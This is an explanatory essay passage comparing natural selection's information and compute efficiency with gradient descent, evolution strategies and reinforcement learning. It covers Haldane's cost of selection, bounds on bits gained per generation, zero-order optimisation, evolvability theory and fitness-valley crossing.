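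Gradient descent may also need only a modified objective to produce well-organised networks. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second network to compress the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, and penalised the main network for reconstruction errors. When they trained a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, the penalty made its neurons' activity more regular. On a problem in modular arithmetic, networks trained with the best version of the method typically learned the general rule in 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without the penalty. Each step takes more computation because the second network also needs training, and the team has tried the method only on small models. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, now think that good organisation may not require open-ended search.

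*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason for optimism. Gradient descent produced partly organised networks, but only with particular numbers of layers and patterns of connections. In the best network, 28% of the connections could each be changed slightly without making the picture unrecognisable.

### Broad objectives and the discount

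Predicting varied human text is a much broader target than a maze exit or a picture of a skull. It rewards small gains in grammar, arithmetic and reasoning, so a network that cannot yet follow a proof can still improve at something that will help it later. Kumar and colleagues worry that training presents these skills in a poor order. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may learn shortcuts specific to the arithmetic in calculus problems.

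Developers can use a curriculum to put the material in a better order, or add self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself and so faces stronger opponents as it improves. But Lehman and Stanley noted in 2011 that such contests can cycle without progress or settle at a mediocre level, and Wang and colleagues point out that no amount of playing Go would teach a system to write poetry.

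An explicit objective increases engineered search's advantage over natural selection when engineers can find a path of steady improvements, but can reduce it when they cannot. In the hard maze, aiming at the goal took about 75 times as many trials as ignoring it. A penalty of that size would cancel most or all of the 10- to 100-fold gain from selecting purely for cognition, though neither figure was measured in a search for intelligence.

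Engineers can limit this risk by dividing their computation equally between an objective-driven search and an open-ended one. They will then need at most twice as much as the better of the two would have needed alone. Splitting the computation protects them only if their open-ended search is about as good as natural selection at finding stepping stones to intelligence. POET's two-dimensional world of gaps, stumps and rough ground is far too simple to test that.

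## How much can selection learn in one generation?

Natural selection changes the genome only through differences in how many offspring animals leave, so everything an animal does in its life affects the gene pool through that one number. Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to work out how much information selection can add to the genome per generation. Their models give answers from a fraction of a bit to tens of thousands of bits.

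A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple estimate of how many bits selection can gain per generation. If a couple has 16 children in a population of constant size, on average only two of them will reproduce. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings, or three bits. For mammals, Yudkowsky suggests about one bit, partly because the fittest do not always survive, and adds that all the genetic variants in the population have to share it. The claim about sharing holds in some models of evolution and fails badly in others.

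### Haldane's cost of selection

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made the first well-known estimate in 1957. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, reconstruct his argument. Suppose that a fraction p of a population of N individuals carries a helpful gene variant, and that those without it are more likely to die, by a proportion s. Each generation then has s(1 − p)N extra deaths, which Haldane called selective deaths. Meanwhile, p rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the deaths by the rise gives N/p, so s cancels out. If the variant starts at frequency p₀, the total by the time everyone carries it is:

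selective deaths = N × ln(1/p₀)

Stronger selection therefore spreads a variant sooner but requires about the same number of deaths. A variant that starts at one in 10,000 takes 9.2N deaths to spread in organisms with one copy of each gene, and 18.4N in a typical case with two copies. Haldane allowed for 30N. He also guessed that selective deaths could not exceed about 10% of the population per generation for long. At that rate, a species could complete one substitution, the full replacement of one variant by another, every 30/0.1 = 300 generations.

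Later biologists found the limit too strict. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every helpful variant, but such an individual is unlikely to exist. Warren Ewens instead used the best individual likely to be alive, and the interval between substitutions fell to about 20 generations for variants with a 1% advantage. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the comparison by counting surplus offspring. If each adult has k offspring on which selection can act, the shortest interval is ln(1/p₀)/ln k generations. Haldane's 10% corresponds to k = 1.1, which gives 97 generations, while k = 2 would give 13.

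The 10% figure had little evidence behind it. Matheson and colleagues calculated the share of deaths that were selective among 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown under eight sets of conditions. That share ranged from 8.5% to 95%. Wild plants face more accidents unrelated to their genes, so the share may be lower for them. The team concluded that there is no general formula for the speed limit when selection acts at more than one stage of life.

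### From deaths to bits

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used Haldane's cost of selection to estimate how fast a population gains genetic information. If a variant had probability p₀ of taking over by chance, selection that makes it take over adds log₂(1/p₀) bits. Haldane's formula gives ln(1/p₀) selective deaths per member of the population, so each bit takes ln 2, or about 0.69, deaths per member. Kimura estimated the loss of fitness from ongoing substitutions at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.199/0.69 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, had accumulated over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

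In 1995, Robert Worden proposed a limit on how fast each part of an organism can gain genetic information. The genetic information expressed in the brain, for example, could grow no faster than a rate set by the selection pressure on the brain, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. If the limit were a tenth of a bit, a lineage would need at least 80 generations to gain one byte of information about how to build a brain.

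Selection makes good use of the evidence it gets, despite these low rates. In a population of clones, selection multiplies each variant's frequency by its relative fitness, which is the same arithmetic as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. However the environment changes, the logarithm of the population's total growth never falls more than ln(1/p₀) behind that of its best variant, where p₀ is that variant's starting frequency. Experiments with *E. coli* bacteria have violated Kimura's relation but agree with this broader kind of bound. No other way of choosing among existing variants could do consistently better with the same evidence, so an engineer's advantage has to come from better evidence or better candidates.

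### MacKay's model of evolution with and without sex

In chapter 19 of his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay showed how much the rate of learning depends on where new variation comes from. Each genome in his model is a string of G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. In every generation, N parents produce 2N offspring, and the fitter half survive.

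Without sex, each child copies one parent, with a few random mutations:

1. Let f be the fraction of good sites and u the average number of mutations per child. When f is above one half, mutations break more sites than they repair, and the average child loses u(2f − 1) good sites.
2. Mutations also make the children differ. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about √u.
3. The net gain is √u − u(2f − 1). The best mutation rate makes this 1/(4(2f − 1)).

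When three quarters of the sites are good, the population gains half a good site per generation, whatever the genome length G. A random genome already has half its sites right, so getting all G sites right takes G bits of information but adds only G/2 good sites. A gain of half a site is therefore worth roughly one bit.

With sex, a child takes each site at random from one of its two parents:

1. This shuffling breaks nothing on average, so the typical child is as fit as its parents.
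2. The number of good sites varies between children with a standard deviation of about √(Gf(1 − f)).
3. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 0.6 times that amount.

With sex, a genome of 10,000 sites, three quarters of them good, gains about 27 good sites per generation, more than 50 times the gain without sex. The gain with sex grows with the square root of the number of sites, so the advantage is larger for longer genomes.

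The two cases differ because a population without sex depends on new mutations, most of which are harmful once the genome is fairly good, so it can tolerate only about one per child. Sex produces wide variation by recombining variants the population already has, and the death of one individual with an unlucky combination can remove many harmful variants at once. Yudkowsky's single shared bit is therefore a reasonable rule for MacKay's asexual population but not for his sexual one.

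### When sites depend on one another

Additive fitness makes the problem unusually easy, because a good mutation helps regardless of what the rest of the genome contains. In real organisms, the effect of one site often depends on others, which geneticists call epistasis. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss the most extreme case, in which changing any site alters the effects of changes at all the others. In that case, a population that starts with a random genome of L sites gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) helpful mutations, or about 17 for a bacterium with five million sites.

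Any further change to that genome would reduce fitness, so selection would appear to be preserving all five million sites, even though nearly all of them would still have their original random letters. The usual way of measuring information in a genome, which is to count the sites that selection preserves, can therefore give too high a figure. For humans, the count gives at least 7% of about 700 megabytes, or 49 megabytes, but the true figure could be much smaller.

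Real genomes fall between the two extremes, and some kinds of epistasis speed up evolution. John Maynard Smith argued that if harmful variants are worse in combination, each selective death can contribute to several substitutions.

### Noise and genetic drift

In MacKay's model, the fitter half of the population always survives, but real animals also die by chance, such as in a flood or when they happen to meet a predator. If genes explained only 1% of the variance in survival, the gain in his sexual population would fall to about a tenth of its original value, by the same square-root rule that applied to selection for cognition.

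Genetic drift adds noise even when every individual faces the same risks. Its strength depends on the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift, which is usually well below the actual headcount. Drift overwhelms selection on a variant when its advantage s is much smaller than 1/Nₑ. Kimura's standard formula for the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to everyone, if the headcount equals Nₑ, is:

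(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Nₑs))

With an effective population size (Nₑ) of 10,000, a common estimate for humans, a mutation that raises fitness by one part in 100,000 has a 0.0061% chance of spreading through the whole population, compared with 0.0050% for a mutation with no effect. With Nₑ = 1,000,000, the same mutation would be 40 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. Selection could therefore have had almost no effect on whether many slight improvements to the brain spread in human ancestors, even though it would have had a large effect in a larger population.

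Selection too weak to overcome drift at any single site can still have a large effect across many sites. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, each under selection this weak. A typical site held only 0.088 bits, because its good variant was only somewhat more common than its bad one. Together, the sites held 88 bits, and the trait they controlled shifted far from its value under drift alone. Brain traits also depend on many variants of tiny effect, so drift need not have stopped them from evolving.

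### A bound that grows with population size

Hledík and colleagues define information by imagining that evolution runs many times from the same start. If selection produces the same DNA letter at a site every time, the site holds two bits. If the letter is as random as it would be without selection, the site holds none. They then prove that a population cannot gain more information per generation than:

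k × N × C

N is the population size, C measures in bits how much relative fitness varies, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents. If the fitter half of the population has all the offspring, C is one bit. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to 20,000 bits per generation.

The limit is N times higher than Kimura's and Worden's, which left out chance. Hledík and colleagues show why with a single helpful variant that starts in one individual. If only that individual reproduces, the variant takes over in one generation, and the population gains one bit for each bit of fitness variation. Such strong selection mostly affects how fast the variant spreads. Very weak selection only slightly raises the odds that the variant eventually takes over, but it can yield up to N bits for each bit of fitness variation. Selection in nature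 is often stronger than this ideal and sometimes reverses direction, so actual gains can be far below the limit.

*Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* (García-Pintos, 2024) derives bounds on how fast a trait can change through selection, mutation and drift. Selection alone can shift a trait's average in one generation by at most the trait's standard deviation times the standard deviation of relative fitness. If hominin brain size had a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, as before, and relative fitness had a standard deviation of 0.5, selection could have changed average brain size by at most 5% per generation. Hominin brains actually grew by 0.001% per generation, thousands of times more slowly.

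### The bits gained since chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lineages split roughly 250,000 generations ago, if we allow 25 years per generation and a little over six million years. The human genome has about three billion DNA letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. At Haldane's original rate, the human lineage had time for only about 830 substitutions, and at Ewens's rate for about 12,500. The information models give these totals:

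| Model | Bits per generation | Total over 250,000 generations | Share of genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes | 0.001% |
| MacKay, without sex | 1 | 31 kilobytes | 0.004% |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 19 megabytes | 2.5% |
| MacKay, with sex | 77,000 | 2.4 gigabytes | 320% |

The 600 bits come from an example in which Nₑ is 10,000 and C is 0.03. Hledík and colleagues think human ancestors are unlikely to have gained information that fast, since some selection was strong and some probably reversed. The last row takes the square root of the genome's full 6 × 10^9 bits. Its total is impossible because MacKay's sexual population would perfect a random genome of that length in about 200,000 generations and then have nothing left to gain. The row's rate also exceeds the limit of 20,000 bits per generation for a population of 10,000. A realistic total therefore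 ranges from kilobytes to perhaps a few megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain.

### Why a few kilobytes can matter

Thirty-one kilobytes is about a twentieth of the text of an average English book. That is far too little to list the brain's connections, but the genome only has to encode rules for growing a brain, and a small change to a rule can have a large effect. For example, if the cells that produce neurons divide once more before producing any, the number of neurons doubles. Picking that change out of a million possible changes of similar complexity takes only 20 bits.

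Similarly, a few hundred lines of code can define a language model and its training procedure, while the trained parameters may fill many gigabytes. Mery's fruit flies also suggest that the ability to learn can improve with little new information. If selection supplied about one bit per generation, the flies gained at most 23 bits over 23 generations, yet they clearly learned faster than the controls.

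Lifetime learning can then add far more information than selection did. Someone who retained just one bit per waking minute would have about nine million bits by age 25. Children inherit none of this through the genome, although people can pass some of it on through teaching and writing.

### From bits to FLOP

How much computation evolution needed depends on how many animals live in each generation, how long they live and how much computation their brains do, as well as on how much information selection gains per generation. A low rate of gain therefore does not by itself mean that evolution needed a lot of computation. On Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain does about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 25 years. Ten million people, Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for the population before agriculture, would do 8 × 10^30 FLOP per generation. That is 8 × 10^30 FLOP per bit if selection gains one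 bit per generation, and about 10^28 if it gains 600.

The 600-bit figure assumed an effective population of only 10,000. If breeders could get the same information from 10,000 actual people, each bit would take about 10^25 FLOP, a thousandth as much. The information limit is the same in both cases, so estimating how much computation engineered search could save requires separate evidence on how large the population had to be.

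Long generations make each trial take more time and computation. *C. elegans* can reproduce about four days after starting life as an egg, by which time its nervous system has done about 3 × 10^9 FLOP on Cotra's figures. A human brain does more than 10^14 times as much in 25 years. Mery's 23 generations of flies took less than a year, but 23 human generations take almost six centuries. The lineage with the most capable brains therefore had few chances to improve them, and each chance used an enormous amount of computation. Engineers can use the gradient to adjust all of a network's parameters after every batch of examples, without waiting a generation for each change.

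## What does gradient information add?

A test score, like an animal's number of offspring, shows little about which parts of a design helped. A network that gets 60% of its answers right may have millions of parameters that need changing, each by a different amount. Trial and error requires inferring those changes from many scores, while backpropagation, the usual way of calculating a gradient, gives a change for every parameter from one trial.

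### How backpropagation works

A forward pass runs the network on an example to get its answer and its error. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b. It multiplies its input x by a to get h, then multiplies h by b to get its answer y. If the correct answer is t, the error is (y − t)². With x = 1, a = 2, b = 3 and t = 5, the forward pass gives h = 2, y = 6 and an error of 1. Backpropagation then starts from the error and works backwards:

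1. The slope of the error with respect to y is 2(y − t) = 2.
2. Multiplying this by h gives the slope for b, which is 4. Multiplying it by b gives the slope for h, which is 6.
3. Multiplying the slope for h by x gives the slope for a, which is also 6.

Raising a by 0.01 should therefore raise the error by about 0.06, and it does: the error becomes 1.0609.

Each step reuses the result of the step before, which limits the work needed in large networks. A forward pass needs about one multiplication per connection. The backward pass needs two, one for the connection's own slope and one to carry the slope back to the previous unit. Together they take about as much work as three forward passes, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. More generally, *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) states that for any program built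 from elementary operations, calculating the gradient adds at most five times the work of running the program. The drawback is that the computer has to keep every intermediate result in memory for the backward pass.

### Estimating slopes from scores

Without backpropagation, the simplest way to find the slopes is to change one parameter at a time and see how the error responds:

gᵢ ≈ [F(θ + ueᵢ) − F(θ)] / u

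Here gᵢ is the slope for parameter i, F is the error, θ stands for all the parameters, and u is a small number. The term eᵢ means that only parameter i changes. Computing all the slopes for a network with d parameters takes d + 1 evaluations of the error.

The alternative is to change every parameter at once by random amounts. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, analyse this estimator:

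g ≈ z × [F(θ + uz) − F(θ)] / u

Now z is a list of d random numbers, and g estimates the whole gradient. The fraction measures the slope along the random direction z, and multiplying it by z gives an estimate for each parameter. These estimates are right on average but extremely noisy, because each one also includes the effects of changing all the other parameters. The squared length of g is typically about d times that of the true gradient, so for a large network almost all of g is noise. A breeding population faces a similar problem, since animals differ at many places in the genome at once.

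### The dimension factor

The noise makes a search take many more steps. Duchi and colleagues studied convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl. At each step, the search draws a random example and may evaluate the error on it at two settings of the parameters. To get within ε of the best possible error, a gradient method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, and the random-perturbation method needs on the order of d/ε². They also proved that no method restricted to pairs of scores can beat the random-perturbation method by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), Nesterov likewise found that random gradient-free methods usually need at most d times as many steps as standard gradient methods.

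Natural selection doesn't get two scores on the same example, because no two animals live through exactly the same events. With only one noisy score per example, the worst case rises to d²/ε² steps, though it stays at about d/ε² if the error is linear in the parameters.

For a network with d = 10^9 parameters, estimating every slope from scores takes about a billion forward passes, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of three. The nominal saving is a factor of 10^9 / 3 ≈ 3 × 10^8, or about eight and a half orders of magnitude. All of this saving comes from how little compute backpropagation needs. As Duchi and colleagues point out, if calculating each slope took as much compute as one evaluation, the two approaches would need the same amount.

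### Why the practical gap is smaller

The factor of d assumes that the error depends on all d directions. Suppose instead that it curves equally in r directions and is flat in the rest. Random changes along the flat directions then don't affect the error. If the scores are free of noise, the random-perturbation method needs about r + 2 times as many steps as gradient descent, however large d is. With r = 100 and two evaluations per step, it needs 204 forward passes for every three that backpropagation needs. The advantage of backpropagation shrinks from a factor of 3 × 10^8 to about 70.

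Genomes have flat directions too, since changes at most sites seem to make little difference to fitness.

A search can also average many random directions before each step. In Duchi and colleagues' analysis, averaging m directions cuts the number of steps about m-fold, until m approaches the number of dimensions being searched. A thousand processors working in parallel can therefore finish nearly a thousand times sooner, but they do about as many evaluations in total, so gradient information still reduces total evaluations by about the same factor.

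Neural network loss functions are not convex, so neither the factor of d nor the smaller factor of r + 2 is a firm prediction for them. We need experiments to measure how much gradients save in practice.

### What selection cannot learn efficiently

Learning theory offers a different comparison, between what can and cannot evolve at all with realistic resources. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, imagines an organism that must respond correctly to n conditions, each either on or off. For example, a cell might need to make one protein depending on which other proteins are present. An ideal function f gives the best response to each combination x, and the organism's genome encodes its own function r. Both take the value +1 or −1. The organism's performance is:

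performance = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

D(x) is how often combination x occurs, and the sum runs over all combinations. The result is 1 for a perfect organism, 0 for one that is right half the time and −1 for one that is always wrong. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences, and picks one that performs noticeably better if there is one. The choice depends only on this total performance. A set of functions is evolvable if the population size and the numbers of experiences and generations needed grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ does.

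Some useful functions pass this test. For example, if the right response is "on" exactly when conditions 1 and 4 are both on, mutations that add, remove or swap one condition will lead to that rule, at least when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Each step has about n² possible mutations, few enough for a population to explore.

Parity functions are hard to learn from overall accuracy alone. A parity function is on when an odd number of conditions in some hidden subset are on. If all combinations of conditions are equally common, every wrong guess at the subset gives the right output exactly half the time, even a guess that leaves out only one condition. Accuracy therefore doesn't improve as guesses get closer, and with 50 conditions there are about 10^15 subsets to try. A learner that can examine individual examples needs only about 50 or 60 of them, because each example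 gives an equation about which conditions are in the subset, and a computer can solve the equations together.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the functions that can evolve in Valiant's model are exactly those a learner could find through correlational queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function and receives only its approximate correlation with the right answers. This is a restricted kind of statistical query. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) describes statistical queries in general as giving the learner estimates of statistical properties of the examples, but never the individual examples.

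Gradient descent has much the same weakness on parity, because the gradients it uses are normally averages over a batch of examples. The parity result is therefore better evidence for looking at individual examples than for using gradients. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys how the theory of statistical queries applies to both optimisation and evolvability. Valiant's test also does not account for the dimension factor, since a search that takes d times as long still counts as feasible, even when d is a billion.

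Valiant accepts that parity functions look biologically unnatural and says the theory predicts this. On this account, evolution reaches complex mechanisms through a series of targets, each evolvable given what earlier stages and the environment have provided.

### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested an evolution strategy, the type of algorithm that had matched A3C on Atari games, on seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They made just 30 variants per round by adding random noise to all the parameters. Until recently, many researchers had assumed that evolutionary algorithms would not work with billions of parameters.

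The models had already learned from large amounts of text, and the aim was to fine-tune them for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For comparison, the team used PPO and GRPO, two common methods of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). Each method had the same total number of attempts. Accuracy on four of the models was:

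| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning with less than 20% as many attempts. At 30 variants per round, 1,000 rounds would test only 30,000 variants, far fewer than the model's 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest that in a model already trained on text, a few directions of parameter change may matter far more than the rest, but they have not tested this.

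PPO and GRPO use backpropagation, but in this task they, like the evolution strategy, learned from a score for each complete answer. By not using gradients, the evolution strategy therefore gave up much less information than it would have in ordinary training on text, where the model gets a detailed error for every word. For this reason, the comparison does not show that gradients are useless.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) tested that harder case on a small scale. Its method, EGGROLL, runs large populations with much less computation. A layer of a network holds a grid of m × n parameters, and ordinary noise needs a separate random number for each. EGGROLL can instead multiply a column of m random numbers by a row of n, so it generates only m + n numbers. Variants can then share most of their arithmetic. For models with a billion parameters,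 this made training about a hundred times faster than a standard evolution strategy with a large population.

The team used evolution to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with up to 1,048,576 variants per step. Its best error on unseen text was 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. Both used 16 sequences of text per step, but the evolutionary run with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor) as the backpropagation run.

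The gap was probably much larger in operations than in GPU-hours. Backpropagation on 16 sequences takes the equivalent of 48 forward passes. If each variant processed one sequence, a step took over a million, or about 22,000 times as many. Small networks tend to leave much of a GPU idle when they process only a few sequences at a time, which may explain why the ratio in GPU-hours was lower. By a common rule of thumb, a transformer with these dimensions has about five million parameters, so the nominal saving from gradients would be a factor of about 1.6 million.

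In this example, gradients saved roughly four orders of magnitude, about two fewer than the simple calculation suggests. The estimate is rough because the two networks had different designs and the evolved one reached a lower error. Smaller populations might have matched the transformer, but a population of two did far worse than larger ones.

Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 7% to 33%. They could not use GRPO, which is gradient-based, on a model of that size because it needed more memory than their hardware had.

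*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) describes a way to do such searches with even less computation, using one evaluation per random direction instead of two. Kaya and Hashemi also calculated that the simplified noise adds only 0.098% to the random error of the estimate in a layer 4,096 units wide. In 14 fine-tuning tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, their version did better than EGGROLL in 11 for the same running time, and significantly worse in none.

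These algorithms appear to follow the same slopes as gradient descent, but with more noise. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, if the random changes are small enough, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows. Replacing gradient descent with such an algorithm would therefore do little to avoid the dead ends where objective-driven search got stuck in the mazes.

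### Where gradients give little

Some design choices have no gradient. For example, a network can have 12 or 13 layers but nothing in between, so developers usually compare architectures by training them. Spiking networks, which imitate neurons more closely than standard networks do, have units that either fire or stay silent, so tiny changes to a parameter often have no effect until one suddenly has a large effect. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses EGGROLL to train such networks without gradients.

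The outside world is another obstacle. A robot's fall or a failed software test gives a score, but backpropagation cannot pass through the floor or the test to show how the score would have changed. Reinforcement learning gets round this by using the slopes of the network alone:

g ≈ R × (gradient of log p)

Backpropagation shows how to make every action the network took more likely. But if the reward is a single number at the end of a long task, that number does not show which actions deserved credit, so the system has to work that out over many attempts.

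The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little information such rewards provide in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the model predicts human-made text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model has become good at predicting. A task that ends in success or failure provides at most one bit, however long it takes. If the model succeeds with probability p, the information in bits is:

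−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals one bit when p is 50%, and 0.08 bits when p is 99%. Ord considered 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for one attempt at a hard reasoning problem, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, an attempt might run to a million tokens. Pre-training would then provide about three million times as much information per token.

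These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may learn less from either source. Much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has little value, while success at a task nearly always matters. Developers can also add rewards for partial success. Reinforcement learning has worked, for example, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in depth, whereas pre-training teaches a broad range.

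How well reinforcement learning scales is disputed. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculated that training typically needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

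Natural selection has the same problem in a more extreme form, because each life gets only one score. An attempt of a million tokens by a model with 10^12 parameters takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, including the backward pass, and provides at most one bit. Selection on human ancestors took between 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP of brain activity per bit, based on the figures in the previous section. Bits from the two sources may not be equally useful, but even very sparse rewards seem to provide information with far less computation than selection on human ancestors did.

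### Learning within a lifetime

Animals' brains can get feedback many times in one life. Someone who throws a ball, for example, sees where it lands and can correct the next throw. Some neuroscientists think that the brain uses such errors to adjust its synapses in roughly the direction that a gradient would give. Neurons probably can't do backpropagation exactly as computers do, because signals would have to travel backwards through connections of matching strength, but approximate gradients might be enough.

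If brains learn this way, gradients give engineers an advantage over evolution's search over genomes, but little or none over lifetime learning. Gradients could then close much of the 10^17-fold gap between Cotra's figures for evolution and for a single human brain, but they would give no reason to expect training to take less than the brain's 10^24 FLOP.

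## What does it cost that every step must survive?

Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce. A new design can therefore evolve only through intermediates that each work well enough to compete with the animals around them. This requirement, called incremental viability, does not apply to engineers. They can start again from scratch, copy a part from an unrelated machine, or take a working machine apart and leave it unusable for a year while they rebuild it.

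### Designs that animals inherited

Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, eat grubs that live inside dead wood. The woodpecker digs them out with its beak, while the aye-aye gnaws a hole and hooks them out with a long, thin finger. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers, so each lineage adapted what it had.

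The vertebrate retina may be a less successful adaptation of an inherited design. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, so light passes through several layers of nerve cells to reach them. The nerve fibres run across the front and leave the eye through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have the opposite arrangement and no blind spot. Reversing the vertebrate retina would take many coordinated changes to how the eye grows, and an animal with a half-reversed retina would probably see worse than one with either design.

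Some biologists deny that the retina is badly designed. Light-sensitive cells use a lot of energy and constantly renew themselves, and their position puts them next to the tissue that supplies them and recycles their pigment. Long support cells called Müller cells also guide light through the layers in front, much as optical fibres do. So the retina is good evidence that selection modifies existing structures, but weaker evidence that this makes vertebrates see much worse.

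Nerve fibres give a clearer case. Signals travel faster in thicker fibres, and much faster in fibres wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that most vertebrates have and squid lack. A squid's giant fibre, about half a millimetre thick, carries signals at roughly 25 metres per second. A mammal's myelinated fibre, only 0.02 millimetres thick, can reach 100 metres per second. Without myelin, speed rises with about the square root of thickness, so a squid would need a fibre 8 millimetres thick to match that speed.

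Bacteria often pick up genes from distant relatives, but animals rarely do, so a squid lineage would have to evolve myelin for itself rather than borrow the vertebrate design. An engineer could copy that design, or use copper wire, which carries signals about two million times as fast as the mammal's fibre.

### How long a fitness valley takes to cross

Sometimes two mutations help only when they occur together, and each does harm alone. The population then faces a fitness valley, a set of intermediate designs worse than both the starting design and the improved one. In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) worked out how long a population that reproduces asexually takes to cross one.

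Let N be the population size, μ₀ and μ₁ the chances per generation that an individual acquires the first and then the second mutation, and s the advantage of having both. Suppose first that the first mutation alone is harmless:

1. About Nμ₀ individuals acquire the first mutation in each generation, and each starts a lineage.
2. Most of these lineages soon die out by chance, but about one in T lasts for T generations. By then it has about T members, so it has had roughly T² chances to acquire the second mutation.
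3. An individual with both mutations has a chance of about s of founding a lineage that takes over. A lineage with the first mutation is therefore likely to succeed once T²μ₁s reaches 1, which means that it has to last 1/√(μ₁s) generations. The share of lineages that last this long is √(μ₁s).

The expected wait, in generations, is one divided by the rate at which successful lineages start:

wait ≈ 1 / (Nμ₀√(μ₁s))

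If the first mutation reduces fitness by δ, and δ is much larger than 2√(μ₁s), selection usually eliminates the lineage sooner. The wait becomes:

wait ≈ δ / (Nμ₀μ₁s)

Both formulas assume that fewer than one individual per generation acquires the first mutation. One of the team's simulated cases had N = 100,000, μ₀ = 10^-6, μ₁ = 4 × 10^-5 and s = 0.1. With those values, the theory gives these waits:

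| Route to the better design | Generations |
|---|---|
| One mutation that helps by itself | 100 |
| Two mutations, the first harmless | 5,000 |
| Two mutations, the first reducing fitness by 2% | 50,000 |
| Three mutations, the first two each leaving fitness 2% below the start | 25 million |

Each additional harmful step multiplies the wait by δ/μ₁, or 500 in this example. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) finds the same kind of scaling, with a crossing rate proportional to the population size times the mutation rate raised to the power of the number of steps. A harmless first step lengthens the wait much less, to only 50 times the wait for a single helpful mutation, even though the second mutation occurs in only one individual in 25,000 per generation.

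Population size also affects how long this takes. If the first step is harmless, a population of fewer than about 500 would usually have to wait until the first mutation had spread to everyone by chance. That takes about 1/μ₀ generations, or a million, compared with 5,000 for the population of 100,000.

A larger population isn't always more likely to cross a valley, however. If another mutation helps immediately, its carriers may take over before any lineage has crossed. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) finds that this immediately helpful mutation is most likely to win in medium-sized populations, even if it leads to a dead end. Smaller and larger populations cross valleys more often.

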